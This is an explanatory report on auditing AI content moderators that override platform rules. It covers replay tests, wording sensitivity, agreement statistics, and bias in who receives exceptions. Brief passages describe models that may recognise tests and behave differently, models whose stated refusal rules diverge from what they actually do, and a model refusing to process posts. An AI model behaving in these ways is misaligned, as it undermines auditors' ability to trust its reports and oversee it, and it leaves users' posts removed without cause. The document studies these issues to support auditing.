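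Indeterminate cases can test that view because decisions in them can be inconsistent without being wrong. Suppose two people post nearly identical satire that breaks a rule, and either keeping or removing it would be defensible. The moderator spares one post and removes the other. Westen's account seems to leave the second person with no grounds for complaint, since the removal was defensible, and that is hard to accept. People tolerate lotteries for scarce things, such as places in an oversubscribed school, because not everybody can have one. Permission to post is not scarce in that way. The platform could have treated both people alike without giving anything up, and it has no reason to give the second person for not doing so.

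Consistency is also useful in practice, whether or not unequal treatment is unjust. People can plan around even a poor rule if they know how moderators will apply it. A hospital deciding whether to post an appeal for medicines gains little from exceptions it can't predict. Platforms therefore have good reason to reduce inconsistency where several answers are acceptable. Where only one answer is right, a platform first has to find out which moderator is giving it, because the quickest way to make three moderators agree may be to retrain the only one that was correct.

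## Testing an AI moderator by giving it the same case again

An auditor can give an AI moderator the same post twice and see whether the decisions differ, so the audit doesn't need Fischman's bounds or the random assignment they depend on. If the auditor submits the post in a new session each time, the model won't have a record of the first submission unless the platform has given it a memory.

A *replay test* gives an AI moderator the same case again, either unchanged or with one feature altered, and compares the decisions. There are six main versions, shown here with the Sri Lankan union's appeal for donated drugs:

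| What changes | Example | What a different decision shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The moderator gets the same post and prompt again | Chance affects the outcome |
| The post's wording | "Please donate insulin" becomes "We need gifts of insulin" | The outcome depends on phrasing |
| The order of the policy text | The drug rule moves from the top of the prompt to the bottom | The outcome depends on layout |
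| An irrelevant fact | The union has a different name | The moderator is sensitive to something it should ignore |
| A relevant fact | The union is selling the drugs at a profit | The moderator is responding to the reason for the exception, as it should |
| The model | Another company's model decides | One of the models is wrong, or either decision is defensible |

The auditor has to keep everything else the same, including the date and any background information the moderator received. The union's appeal qualified for an exception in May 2022 but not in December, after Meta had ended its allowance, so a moderator that reaches different decisions for those two dates may be right both times.

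### The same post twice

Let *p* be the chance that the moderator overrides the rule on a particular post. Two independent runs disagree if the first overrides and the second does not, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which is equally likely. So:

disagreement between two runs = 2p(1 − p)

If a moderator overrides the rule on a post with probability *p*, two independent runs on that post will reach different decisions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero if the moderator always or never overrides the rule, and it peaks at 50 percent when *p* is one half. A moderator that overrides the rule 90 percent of the time will reach different decisions in 18 percent of pairs of runs.

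The auditor has to calculate the chance that two runs will differ on each post and then take the average, because the overall override rate doesn't show how often runs differ. A moderator with an override rate of 4 percent might spare the same 4 posts in every 100 each time, and then its runs would never differ. If every post instead had a 4 percent chance of being spared, two runs would differ on 7.7 percent of posts.

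The auditor estimates how often two runs of the same case disagree by running the case repeatedly. If a moderator overrides the rule in *k* of *n* runs, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is 2k(n − k) ÷ [n(n − 1)]. Six overrides in 20 runs give 44 percent. With only a few runs, the auditor can easily miss rare changes of decision. If the chance of an override is 5 percent on each run, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 runs will all give the same answer.

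Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, ran this test on 500 hard cases, all drawn from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked each of three models 20 times per case which party should win. Although they set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 percent. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences when a company's servers do the same calculation in a different order or on different hardware, but outsiders can't confirm this.

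A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. Someone who reviewed only one answer from a pair would have had no reason to suspect that the result was partly due to chance.

These percentages sound worse than they are, because a question counted as unstable if just one answer in 20 differed from the rest. Two randomly chosen runs on such a question would disagree only 10 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions with a single differing answer. All three models date from 2024, and every question had already divided a panel of judges. Most posts are much easier, but the ones that matter here are the few that might deserve an exception, and those are probably closer to the split appeals.

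Other tasks show a similar pattern. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often models that grade other models' answers changed their verdicts on a repeat. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent. Small open-weight models may be steadier. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had several of them flag harmful content with three different random seeds, and the standard deviation of their error rates was at most 1.2 percentage points. With differences this small, most of the individual decisions were probably the same, though even equal error rates wouldn't prove it.

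### Rewording the post or rearranging the policy

To test whether wording affects decisions, an auditor writes several versions of a post and asks people who have not seen the decisions to confirm that the meaning is unchanged. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines two measures. The *mismatch rate* is the share of cases in which the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across the rewordings. The *non-determinism rate* is the share in which the rewordings produce at least two different answers. If nine of ten rewordings give the same result as the original and one does not, the case counts toward the non-determinism rate but not the mismatch rate. The non-determinism rate therefore shows how often a user could have changed the decision by rewording the post.

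Borderline cases are far more sensitive to wording than clear ones. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models judge which requirements an automatic checker could verify, then repeated the test with the same requirements rewritten as neutral template sentences. Claude Opus changed its answer on 33 percent of the borderline cases but only 5 percent of the clear ones, and GPT-4o changed its answer on 44 percent and 7 percent. GPT-4o had been almost perfectly stable when another model did the rewording, so a model that passes one kind of rewording test may still fail another. This task is very different from moderation, but the practical advice still applies. An auditor should reword posts for which an exception is plausible, because almost any moderator will look consistent on ordinary posts.

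The policy's layout can matter too, as the playlist experiment showed. Palla and colleagues cite research in which models performed worse when the relevant information moved to a different place in a long input. Moderation policies are long, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's at about 26,000 words. *Case as Judge* (2026) also warns that minor changes in how a policy is worded or presented can change decisions on the same content.

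None of these sources measures how often reordering the rules alone would change an override, so an auditor would have to test each system separately. The auditor would shuffle sections whose order has no meaning while keeping each exception next to the rule it qualifies. If decisions change, staff who add a rule about firearms may also be changing the outcome of medical appeals without knowing it.

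### Irrelevant and relevant facts

*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that adding signs of a speaker's ethnicity changed some models' hate-speech decisions. Swapping identities raises problems of its own, but an auditor needs no theory of discrimination to run the simplest tests, which change irrelevant facts such as the name of the hospital, the time of the post or the number of digits in the account name.

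Counting changed decisions is a poor way to score these tests. Suppose a moderator spares the original post with probability 0.8 and the altered one with probability 0.6. One run of each will disagree 44 percent of the time. But two runs of the original would disagree 32 percent of the time anyway, and two runs of the altered post 48 percent, an average of 40. The alteration has added only 4 points, which is the square of the gap between the two probabilities:

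extra disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)²

A 20-point difference in how often two versions of a post get an exception barely shows up in a count of changed decisions. Running each version many times and comparing the override rates works better. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size on a single post, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs roughly 80 runs of each version. The auditor can also spread the runs over many posts with the same alteration.

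A moderator that removes everything would pass every test so far, but it would fail one that changes a relevant detail, because the decision should then change too. For the union's post, the auditor might remove the medicine shortage, change the donation to a sale, or replace the hospital supplies with recreational painkillers. If the moderator still makes an exception, it isn't responding to the reason for the exception.

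Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, turned this test around by keeping the text fixed and changing the rule. One rule covered harmful intent, and another covered usable instructions for causing harm. Someone who asks how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the first rule but not the second, since the question contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 flagged that question under both. Across the texts for which the two rules require different answers, these are the shares on which two stronger models got both answers right:

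| Collection of texts | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 29% | 25% |
| X-Sensitive | 39% | 34% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 53% | 47% |
| ToxicChat | 17% | 7% |

Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25 percent of the time. The models did worse than that on ToxicChat because they tended to give the same answer under both rules.

Errors in the answer key may account for some of the failures. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and formulas turned those scores into the key's answers. When five people labelled a sample of 200 texts, their majority label matched the key on 84 percent of texts for intent and 98 percent for instructions. Errors of that size could hardly explain scores as low as 7 or 17 percent. The models seem to have reacted to how harmful a text was in general, which is a bad sign for overrides because a moderator has to be able to find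 that the union's post breaks the drug rule and, separately, that removing it would defeat the rule's purpose.

### Giving the case to another model

Equally accurate models can still disagree about individual posts. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. The resulting models had similar accuracy, but about 30 percent of texts could get a different decision depending on the seed. Human annotators had agreed unanimously on some of these texts, so the difficulty of the texts can't fully explain the disagreement. These were older classifiers that learned from labels, so the 30 percent figure isn't an estimate for models that read a policy.

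Newer models also disagree. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that several earlier studies found marked disagreement between LLMs about the same content. On the split appeals, any two of the three models chose the same party 70 to 79 percent of the time. The models were also unstable on different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three, though that is about twice as many as expected if each model's instability were independent of the others'. Using a second model can therefore reveal doubtful posts that the first decides the same way every time. The disagreement doesn't show which model is right, so people should review the posts on which the two differ.

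### Agreement on the overrides alone

Suppose two systems decide the same 1,000 posts. The stricter one overrides the rules on 4 percent of them and the more lenient one on 10 percent, and they agree on 91 percent:

| | Lenient system overrides | Lenient system follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict system overrides** | 25 | 15 |
| **Strict system follows the rule** | 75 | 885 |

Nearly all of the agreement comes from the 885 posts on which neither system made an exception. The systems share only 25 overrides, or 2.5 percent of posts. A better measure leaves out the 885:

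overlap = posts both override ÷ posts either overrides = 25 ÷ 115, or about 22 percent

Cohen's kappa also reveals the problem. The systems would agree on 86.8 percent of posts by chance alone, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.868) ÷ (1 − 0.868), or about 0.32. Gwet's AC1, another common statistic that corrects for chance, doesn't reveal it. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently so that it doesn't drop sharply when one answer is rare, and on this table it is about 0.90. Both calculations are correct, but AC1 is still raised by agreement on all the posts that neither system spared.

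Different override rates limit how high the overlap can be. Even if the lenient system had spared every post the strict one did, the overlap would have been only 40 percent. An auditor should therefore also report the shared overrides as a percentage of each system's total. Both systems spared 25 posts, which is 63 percent of the strict system's 40 overrides and 25 percent of the lenient system's 100.

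The same problem arises with two runs of one system. Suppose a moderator has an even chance of sparing each of 40 posts in 1,000 and never spares the rest. On average, two runs will agree on 98 percent of all posts, but both will spare only 10 posts while at least one spares 30, an overlap of a third. Overrides therefore need their own agreement measure, separate from any figure the platform publishes for all decisions.

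### Two models and 4,000 Bluesky posts

The best recent evidence on agreement between AI moderators comes from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are open to researchers. Majumdar's team collected 4,000 posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful, similar posts it had not labelled, and posts from reputable organisations. The team gave several models Bluesky's policy and had them assign each post one of nine harm labels, an "other unsafe" label, or no label.

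Majumdar and colleagues examined whether models chose the same label (*decision consistency*) and whether they relied on the same parts of the policy (*judgment consistency*). On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had an agreement score (AC1) of 0.78. Agreement was higher in the other groups, but that is less impressive because people judged only 2.7 percent of the random posts unsafe. Two models could agree on nearly all of those posts by flagging none of them.

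The same caution applies to another of the study's findings. When the researchers gave the models more or less of the policy, Gemma's decision on whether to flag stayed the same for 95 percent of random posts, and Qwen's for 96 percent. The 4 or 5 percent of posts whose decisions changed outnumber all the posts that people considered unsafe.

The researchers asked each model to quote the passages that supported its decision. 40 percent of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. When the models chose the same label, they tended to cite the same rules most often (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For example, Gemma treated a crude insult aimed at Christ as an attack on Christians, while Qwen treated it as rudeness. The models wrote these explanations after deciding, so the citations do not establish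 what caused the decisions.

Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their kappa was only 0.27 on this question and 0.25 on which model had better support in the policy, compared with 0.81 when they had labelled the posts themselves. Some drop was to be expected, since these were only the posts that had divided the models. Still, two experts may disagree about such posts, so an auditor should let them answer that both decisions are defensible.

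None of these models had the power to override a rule. Each also judged each post only once per setting, at a temperature of zero, so some of the differences between models may be the kind of run-to-run variation seen in the legal experiment.

### Asking a model what its rules are

It would be much cheaper to ask a moderator when it makes exceptions than to test it on thousands of posts. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, checked how far such answers can be trusted, using chatbots' rules about which requests they refuse. Mittal asked four models to describe their policy in 45 categories of harm. A judge model sorted each answer into absolute refusal, refusal with stated conditions, or a rule that also depended on how the user framed the request. Answers too vague to test went into a separate group. The four models then responded to thousands of requests in new conversations,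 and each got a score for how often its behaviour matched its stated rule:

| Model | Score | Categories with no testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0% |

In most failures, a model had said it would always refuse a type of request and then complied. DeepSeek, for example, claimed that it always refused to help with religious proselytizing, but then helped. All four models described the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories.

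Mittal describes the judge model as external to the test, but it was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models under test, so the exact scores warrant some caution. The results may also not carry over fully to moderators, which would have a written policy, whereas a chatbot's refusals come from its training. Even so, the gap is large enough that a platform shouldn't accept a model's description of its own exceptions as evidence of what it does. An auditor can instead use the description to make predictions and test them. If a moderator states that it never makes exceptions for threats, the auditor can replay threats with increasingly sympathetic facts and see whether it makes one.

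### Testing the system that the platform runs

An auditor with access to the same model a platform uses may still be testing a different moderator. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a moderation policy is only one layer in a stack of instructions. The company that built the model may have added its own instructions, which the model should prioritize over the platform's. They call for tests of how a change to the prompt affects the whole stack.

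Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, compared two routes to the same chatbots. In October 2025 they sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through their websites and through their programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build the models into other software. The study concerns how chatbots restrict their own answers, not how they moderate other people's posts. Human annotators and two AI judges decided which answer in each pair was more restricted:

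| Who judged | Gemini: website more restricted | Gemini: API more restricted | ChatGPT: website more restricted | ChatGPT: API more restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion that the websites are consistently stricter seems too strong. The people saw almost no difference, and a split of 6 to 4 could easily be chance. The researchers also collected only one answer per statement from each route, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the gaps. Answer length is more convincing evidence that the routes differ. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were a third longer through the API.

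Because the way an auditor accesses the model can affect its decisions, the test should use the platform's full configuration: the model version, every layer of instructions, the temperature, any filter that runs before or after the model, and any context the platform adds. A moderator that normally receives news about medicine shortages may look needlessly strict if the test leaves that news out.

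The auditor should also count the posts on which the model gives no decision. Gemini blocked every attempt by Lipphardt's team to use it as a third judge of the answers, and in the Bluesky study it refused to process up to 0.7 percent of the posts that Bluesky had labelled. If the platform removes such posts by default, the refusals lead to removals that no rule required.

### Consistent but arbitrary

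A moderator that always returns the same output for the same input may still be deciding arbitrarily. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to James Shull, a judge whom the Supreme Court of Virginia removed for deciding a child custody matter by tossing a coin. If he had tossed a coin in advance for every possible case and written the results in a book, he would have given the same answer every time, but his decisions would have been just as arbitrary. The classifiers in the study by Gomez and colleagues come fairly close to this, since the random seed used in training determined some of their decisions, and rerunning the finished model would not reveal it.

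This is a good objection to relying on identical input alone, and the other replay tests answer part of it. A reworded post would get a new entry in the book and a new coin toss, so the decisions would start to vary. A moderator that spares every post containing the word "hospital" would pass many rewording tests, but it would fail when the auditor kept the word and changed the facts so that the exception no longer made sense.

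Some faults pass all of these tests because the moderator makes the same error every time. It could, for example, be consistently too harsh on satire. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that AI essay graders gave steady scores but each had its own bias, so averaging repeated runs made the scores more precise without correcting the bias. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models' scores agreed almost perfectly across runs (0.89 to 0.97 on a version of kappa for several raters), but their kappa with human raters was only 0.56 to 0.75.

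At a temperature of zero, a moderator that would otherwise leave a post up 55 percent of the time may always leave it up. Users with identical posts then get the same treatment, which is a real benefit, but the platform can no longer tell that the case was close. To find such cases, it can run a sample of posts several times each at a higher temperature, without acting on the results, and send the ones with mixed decisions to human reviewers.

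### When the system can recognise a test

A replay test measures little if the system behaves differently during tests, which can happen even if the model itself does not. Many platforms keep a digital fingerprint of content they have already judged, so a second copy of a post may get the stored decision without reaching the model, and the auditor would record perfect consistency. Websites may also block automated tests. Lipphardt's team had to enter each question by hand after the chatbots' websites blocked their attempt to automate the process.

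A model might also detect the test, because invented posts tend to be tidier than real ones and lack replies, spelling mistakes and an account history. The best protection is to send real posts through the ordinary queue, with stored decisions switched off for the sample and the results withheld from users.

To check whether the test conditions made a difference, the auditor can then take posts that the moderator has already decided in live use, replay each one twice with the original context, and compare the three decisions. If the two replays disagree on 2 percent of posts but the live decision differs from a replay on 6 percent, the gap is probably not due to chance in a large sample. The override rates should match too. If the moderator overrode the rules to spare 4 percent of those posts in live use but only 1 percent in the replays, it was not working under the same conditions, and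 the auditor should find out why before relying on any of the other tests. Only the platform can supply the live decisions and the exact context, so an outside researcher with only API access cannot run this check.

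## Bias in who receives an exception

Suppose an AI moderator overrides the rules to spare 6 percent of rule-breaking posts in Sinhala but only 4 percent of those in Tamil. Tamil speakers might well call it biased, and they could mean any of three things:

- **Rate gap:** the moderator grants exceptions to one group's posts more often than to another's.
- **Unequal treatment:** the moderator decides similar posts differently because of the group involved.
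- **Error gap:** the moderator's exceptions are wrong more often for one group than for another.

The two percentages establish a rate gap and nothing more. Suppose the moderator ignores language completely, and spares 22 percent of medical appeals and 2 percent of all other rule-breaking posts:

| | Tamil posts | Spared | Sinhala posts | Spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical appeals | 100 | 22 | 200 | 44 |
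| Other posts | 900 | 18 | 800 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 60 |

Sinhala speakers receive more exceptions only because twice as many of their posts are medical appeals.

Treatment can also be unequal when the overall rates are equal. If the moderator spared only 12 percent of the Sinhala appeals, it would spare 24 of them and 16 other posts, which is 4 percent overall, the same as in Tamil. But a Sinhala appeal would be little more than half as likely to be spared as a Tamil one.

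A difference in how often groups receive exceptions can be worth investigating even when the moderator treats similar posts alike. If one group needs exceptions far more often, the rule probably fits that group's circumstances poorly.

An audit also has to specify whether it is comparing the groups that wrote the posts or the groups the posts are about. An exception for a post that insults Tamil people helps its author and may hurt the people insulted. Most of the moderation research below sorts texts by the people they mention, which outsiders can determine more easily than who wrote them.

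### How a neutral rule can have biased exceptions

A written rule can be fair while the exceptions to it are not, because exceptions depend on choices that the rule leaves open. Suppose a rule calls for removing 20 percent of the posts from each of two groups. If the moderator makes exceptions for a quarter of those posts in the first group and a tenth in the second, it removes 15 percent of the first group's posts and 18 percent of the second's.

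Bias in exceptions can arise without hostility. Meta's staff found the Sri Lankan union's post because they were monitoring that crisis, and they could easily have missed the same need in a country they were not monitoring. An AI moderator may likewise recognise a good reason for an exception more readily in situations that were common in its training data.

US drug law offers an example of biased discretion around a neutral threshold. In 2010, Congress raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams to 280. Tuttle (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, found that the share of cases sentenced at 280 grams then rose sharply, and disproportionately for Black and Hispanic defendants. Dealers had no reason to start carrying the amount that triggers the longer sentence. More likely, officials had some choice over which quantity to use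 and chose more harshly for some groups.

Discretion can also reduce bias. Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012) point out in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* that judges with more freedom might act on stereotypes, but they might also compensate for biased prosecutors or for policies that fall more heavily on minorities. A moderator could similarly make exceptions for posts that a poorly designed rule treats unfairly, and the group disadvantaged by the rule would then receive exceptions at a higher rate. In theory either effect could be larger, so auditors have to measure them.

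### Swapping identities

The most direct test for unequal treatment is to change only the group that a post refers to. For example, an auditor could replace a hospital in Jaffna, where most people are Tamil, with one in Galle, where most are Sinhalese. The auditor then runs both versions many times and compares how often the moderator makes an exception. Since the rest of the post is identical, a consistent difference must come from the change.

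One difficulty is that the speaker's identity sometimes should matter. A slur can be friendly between members of the group it targets and an attack when an outsider uses it, so a moderator that ignored who was speaking would get one of those cases wrong.

Another is that real posts from different groups differ in more than a name. They may use different dialects, jokes and references, and a moderator can react to these even if it ignores explicit labels. A developer can also train a system to pass the test. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, provide some evidence that this training carries over poorly to ordinary text. They ran more than 560,000 texts through five moderation systems: OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's, Meta's Llama Guard, and Perspective, an older toxicity detector from Jigsaw. For the systems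 that give a yes or no, they measured how often each wrongly flagged harmless text about nine identity groups:

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false positive rate for all texts

For example, Anthropic's system flagged about 8 percent of the harmless texts in one collection but about 25 percent of the harmless ones about men, for a score of nearly 3.

Another collection consisted of short phrases built from templates, such as "hug" followed by an identity term. OpenAI had trained its system on similar templates. On these phrases, the system scored zero for six of the nine groups and 0.1 for religions other than Christianity. But across all the short comments and posts in the study, it scored 2.19 for those religions, so it wrongly flagged harmless text about them at more than twice the usual rate. The training had also failed for sexual orientation, since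 the system scored 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for "straight" even on the template phrases.

Auditors can make the test harder to train for by building swaps from recent real posts and keeping the swaps private. Members of the groups concerned should check that both versions read naturally.

### Comparing real posts after adjusting for content

An auditor can also leave posts as they are and use a regression to adjust for differences in content. The regression estimates how much the chance of an exception differs between groups when other recorded features are the same.

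Proebsting and colleagues compared how five moderation systems treated harmless texts about different groups, adjusting for length, the type of collection, and whether a slur or slang term identified the group. Texts about non-Christian religions were more likely to be wrongly flagged on all five systems, and their odds of a wrongful flag were about three times as high on OpenAI's. Texts about men and about white people were also more likely to be wrongly flagged on most systems, so minorities were not the only groups affected.

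This method can adjust only for what somebody recorded. One of the study's collections includes film and television episode summaries with ratings suitable for teenagers. These summaries dominate the group of longer texts, where OpenAI's system had a suppression score of 5.05 for men. The researchers read 50 of the system's wrongful flags in that group and found that 29 involved violence. If the summaries about men contain more shootings, the system may have been reacting to the shootings, which the regression could not adjust for because it did not include a measure of violence. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the results to the identity terms alone because of differences like this.

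The reasons for the wrongful flags are informative too. The systems were more likely to flag disability-related text for self-harm and text about non-Christian religions for hate. An auditor who breaks exceptions down by rule may find similar patterns that an overall figure conceals. (The systems in this study date from 2024 and had no power to override anything, so the results bear on how bias gets into the rule verdict.)

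An auditor can also hide bias by adjusting for too much. Suppose a moderator misreads many Tamil medical appeals as drug sales and therefore refuses them exceptions. If the auditor compares only posts that the moderator labeled the same way, Tamil posts may appear to be treated no differently from posts in another language, because the labels are biased. Researchers who study race and sentencing have argued over this problem.

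### Race and sentencing after *Booker*

When the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in *Booker*, critics feared that judges would use their new freedom in ways that favored white defendants. Two large studies have conflicting findings on whether this happened.

*Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) analyzed about 900,000 criminal sentences from 1994 to 2010. Before *Booker*, Black defendants received about 2.5 months more than white defendants with similar offences and records. After *Booker*, the gap grew by about two months, or 4 percent of the average sentence, partly because of exceptions to the guidelines. Compared with similar white defendants, Black defendants became 0.7 percentage points more likely to receive a sentence above the guideline range and 1.2 points less likely to receive one below it, though the second result was not quite statistically significant.

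Yang also compared judges in courts that assign cases at random. The sentencing gap between Black defendants and similar white defendants was 5.5 months larger among judges who joined the bench after *Booker* than among their colleagues. She suggests that judges appointed earlier had grown used to the guidelines and kept following them. However, most of the new judges in her data were George W. Bush's appointees. When she allowed for that, the estimate fell to 4.4 months and was no longer statistically significant. Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, later found that Republican-appointed judges gave Black defendants 3 months more than similar defendants who were not Black, so politics may explain part of what looked like an effect of experience.

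Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, found no sudden increase in the racial gap in sentences. They followed cases from arrest to sentence and looked for abrupt changes in the 12 or 18 months around the ruling. Judges immediately began departing from the guidelines more often, in about 40 percent of cases instead of 30, but Black defendants benefited at least as much as white defendants did.

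One reason for the conflicting answers is that the studies adjusted for different things. Yang's main estimate adjusts for the final offence level, which depends on the charges the prosecutor chose, the plea bargain and the judge's findings of fact. If any of those steps puts Black defendants at a disadvantage, adjusting for the result hides it. Starr and Rehavi adjusted for the offence recorded at arrest. They also showed how much the choice matters, by estimating the change in the racial gap between May 2003 and September 2009 in both ways:

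| Adjusting for | Change in the Black–white gap |
|---|---|
| Offence at arrest | −2.1 months (not significant) |
| Final offence level and mandatory minimum | +3.3 months |

The racial gap in offence levels had narrowed over those years, so adjusting for offence level removed less of the sentencing gap in later cases and made the remainder seem to grow. Starr and Rehavi call this the "changing yardstick" problem. The Sentencing Commission had reported that the gap roughly quadrupled. Starr and Rehavi are even more critical of that analysis because it also adjusted for whether the judge had departed from the guidelines, which removes the effect of exceptions from a study of whether exceptions are biased.

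The choice of measure can't fully explain the difference in results, because Yang still found that the gap grew, by 2.6 months, when she repeated her analysis using the offence at arrest. The time span seems to matter more. When she used Starr and Rehavi's short window, her results agreed with theirs. In her main analysis, the gap was 1.6 months wider in the first three years after *Booker* than before it, and 3.2 months wider after the Court gave judges still more freedom in December 2007. A study with a short window cannot detect a change that late. Starr and Rehavi chose a short window because so much else changes over several years, including the mix of cases and the judges.

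Each study could be right about the period it suits best. Judges do not seem to have used their new discretion against Black defendants right away, and the gap may have widened later for reasons that are hard to attribute to *Booker*. But the studies still conflict over the longer period, because Starr and Rehavi's arrest-based estimate for 2003 to 2009 shows no growth in the gap. Part of the conflict may arise because Yang measures the gap against its earlier trend. White defendants' sentences had been rising before *Booker* while Black defendants' stayed flat, so this method could count a gap that stopped narrowing as an increase.

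An auditor can avoid some of these problems by running the old and new versions of an AI moderator on the same posts. When adjusting for content, the auditor should use features that do not depend on the moderator, such as an independent system's verdict on whether a post breaks the rules.

Bias can also enter before the moderator sees a post. If users report one group's posts more often, or a filter sends more of them for review, a moderator that treats every post fairly will still remove too many of that group's posts. Starr and Rehavi describe a similar problem in criminal sentencing, where they attribute at least half, and possibly all, of the racial gap that remained after their adjustments to prosecutors' decisions to bring charges with mandatory minimums.

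### Error rates and borderline posts

A panel of experts can look for an error gap by reviewing the moderator's exceptions and calculating what share were wrong for each group. Researchers have tested police searches in a similar way, by comparing how often searches of different racial groups turn up drugs. A lower success rate for Black drivers suggests that the police search them on weaker grounds. For exceptions that spare posts, a higher error rate for one group would suggest that the moderator is too generous to that group.

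That inference can fail, because an average mixes obvious cases with borderline ones. Suppose an exception is right for 90 percent of strong candidates and 60 percent of borderline ones, and the moderator spares every post of both kinds:

| | Strong candidates | Borderline posts | Total spared | Wrong exceptions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 10 | 40 | 7 | 17.5% |
| Group B | 10 | 50 | 60 | 21 | 35% |

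The error rate is twice as high for group B, even though the moderator applies the same standard to both groups. If the moderator started refusing all of group B's borderline posts, the group would lose 50 exceptions, 30 of which were right. Its error rate would still fall to 10 percent, which would look like an improvement.

A better test focuses on borderline cases. The panel can grade the strength of each case for an exception before seeing the moderator's decision, and the auditor can then compare how often each group gets an exception at each grade. Alternatively, the auditor can run a slightly stricter version of the moderator on the same posts and examine those that only the normal version exempts. If those exceptions are wrong 40 percent of the time for one group and 10 percent for another, the moderator is applying a stricter standard to the second group.

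Both versions of the test rely on the panel's grades. Experts who misread Tamil posts will consistently misgrade them, so the panel needs members who know each community well. The panel should also review posts that were denied an exception, because a group can have a very low error rate among the few exceptions it gets even if the moderator usually overlooks its deserving posts.

### When the average improves but some groups do not

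LEDGER, the method that adds a playbook of tested rules to a platform's policy, was partly meant to reduce errors that fall on particular groups. Badhe and Tiwari measured how often a model wrongly labelled a post hate speech when it mentioned a protected group but was not hateful. On the HateXplain test, this rate fell from 41 to 17 percent of 137 posts. The gains were uneven:

| Group mentioned | Posts | Wrongly called hate speech, policy alone | With playbook |
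|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 11 | 81.8% | 63.6% |
| African people | 23 | 60.9% | 34.8% |
| Islam | 19 | 57.9% | 21.1% |
| White people | 9 | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Gay people | 29 | 31.0% | 0% |
| Arabs | 4 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Refugees | 17 | 23.5% | 0% |
| Women | 29 | 13.8% | 0% |

No group did worse, but the gap between the best and worst results narrowed only from 68 percentage points to 64. The result also depended on which model wrote the playbook. Gemini 4 Argon wrote the playbook described above. With one by Claude Opus 5.5, the overall rate fell only to 26 percent, and the rate for posts mentioning African people did not fall at all.

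On Social Bias Frames, a test of implied prejudice, the share of harmless posts wrongly judged to be violations rose from 7.4 to 18.5 percent. The model had been missing veiled prejudice on this test, so the playbook gave more space to rules that identify violations, and stricter rules can be expected to catch some harmless posts too. But the rates are based on only 27 posts, so mistakes rose from two to five, which could easily be chance. The group percentages in the table also rest on small samples, and a single post about Arabs changes that group's rate by 25 percentage points.

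### How many posts an audit needs

Because exceptions are rare, an audit needs many posts to compare them between groups. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the true override rates for two groups, the auditor needs roughly this many posts from each:

posts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so the auditor will wrongly report a gap about one time in 20 when there is none. The 0.84 gives 80 percent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For override rates of 4 and 6 percent:

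7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,860 posts per group

An audit has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting this gap with 1,000 posts per group, and about a one in ten chance with 100. A finding of "no significant difference" in an audit of a few hundred posts is therefore very weak evidence of fairness.

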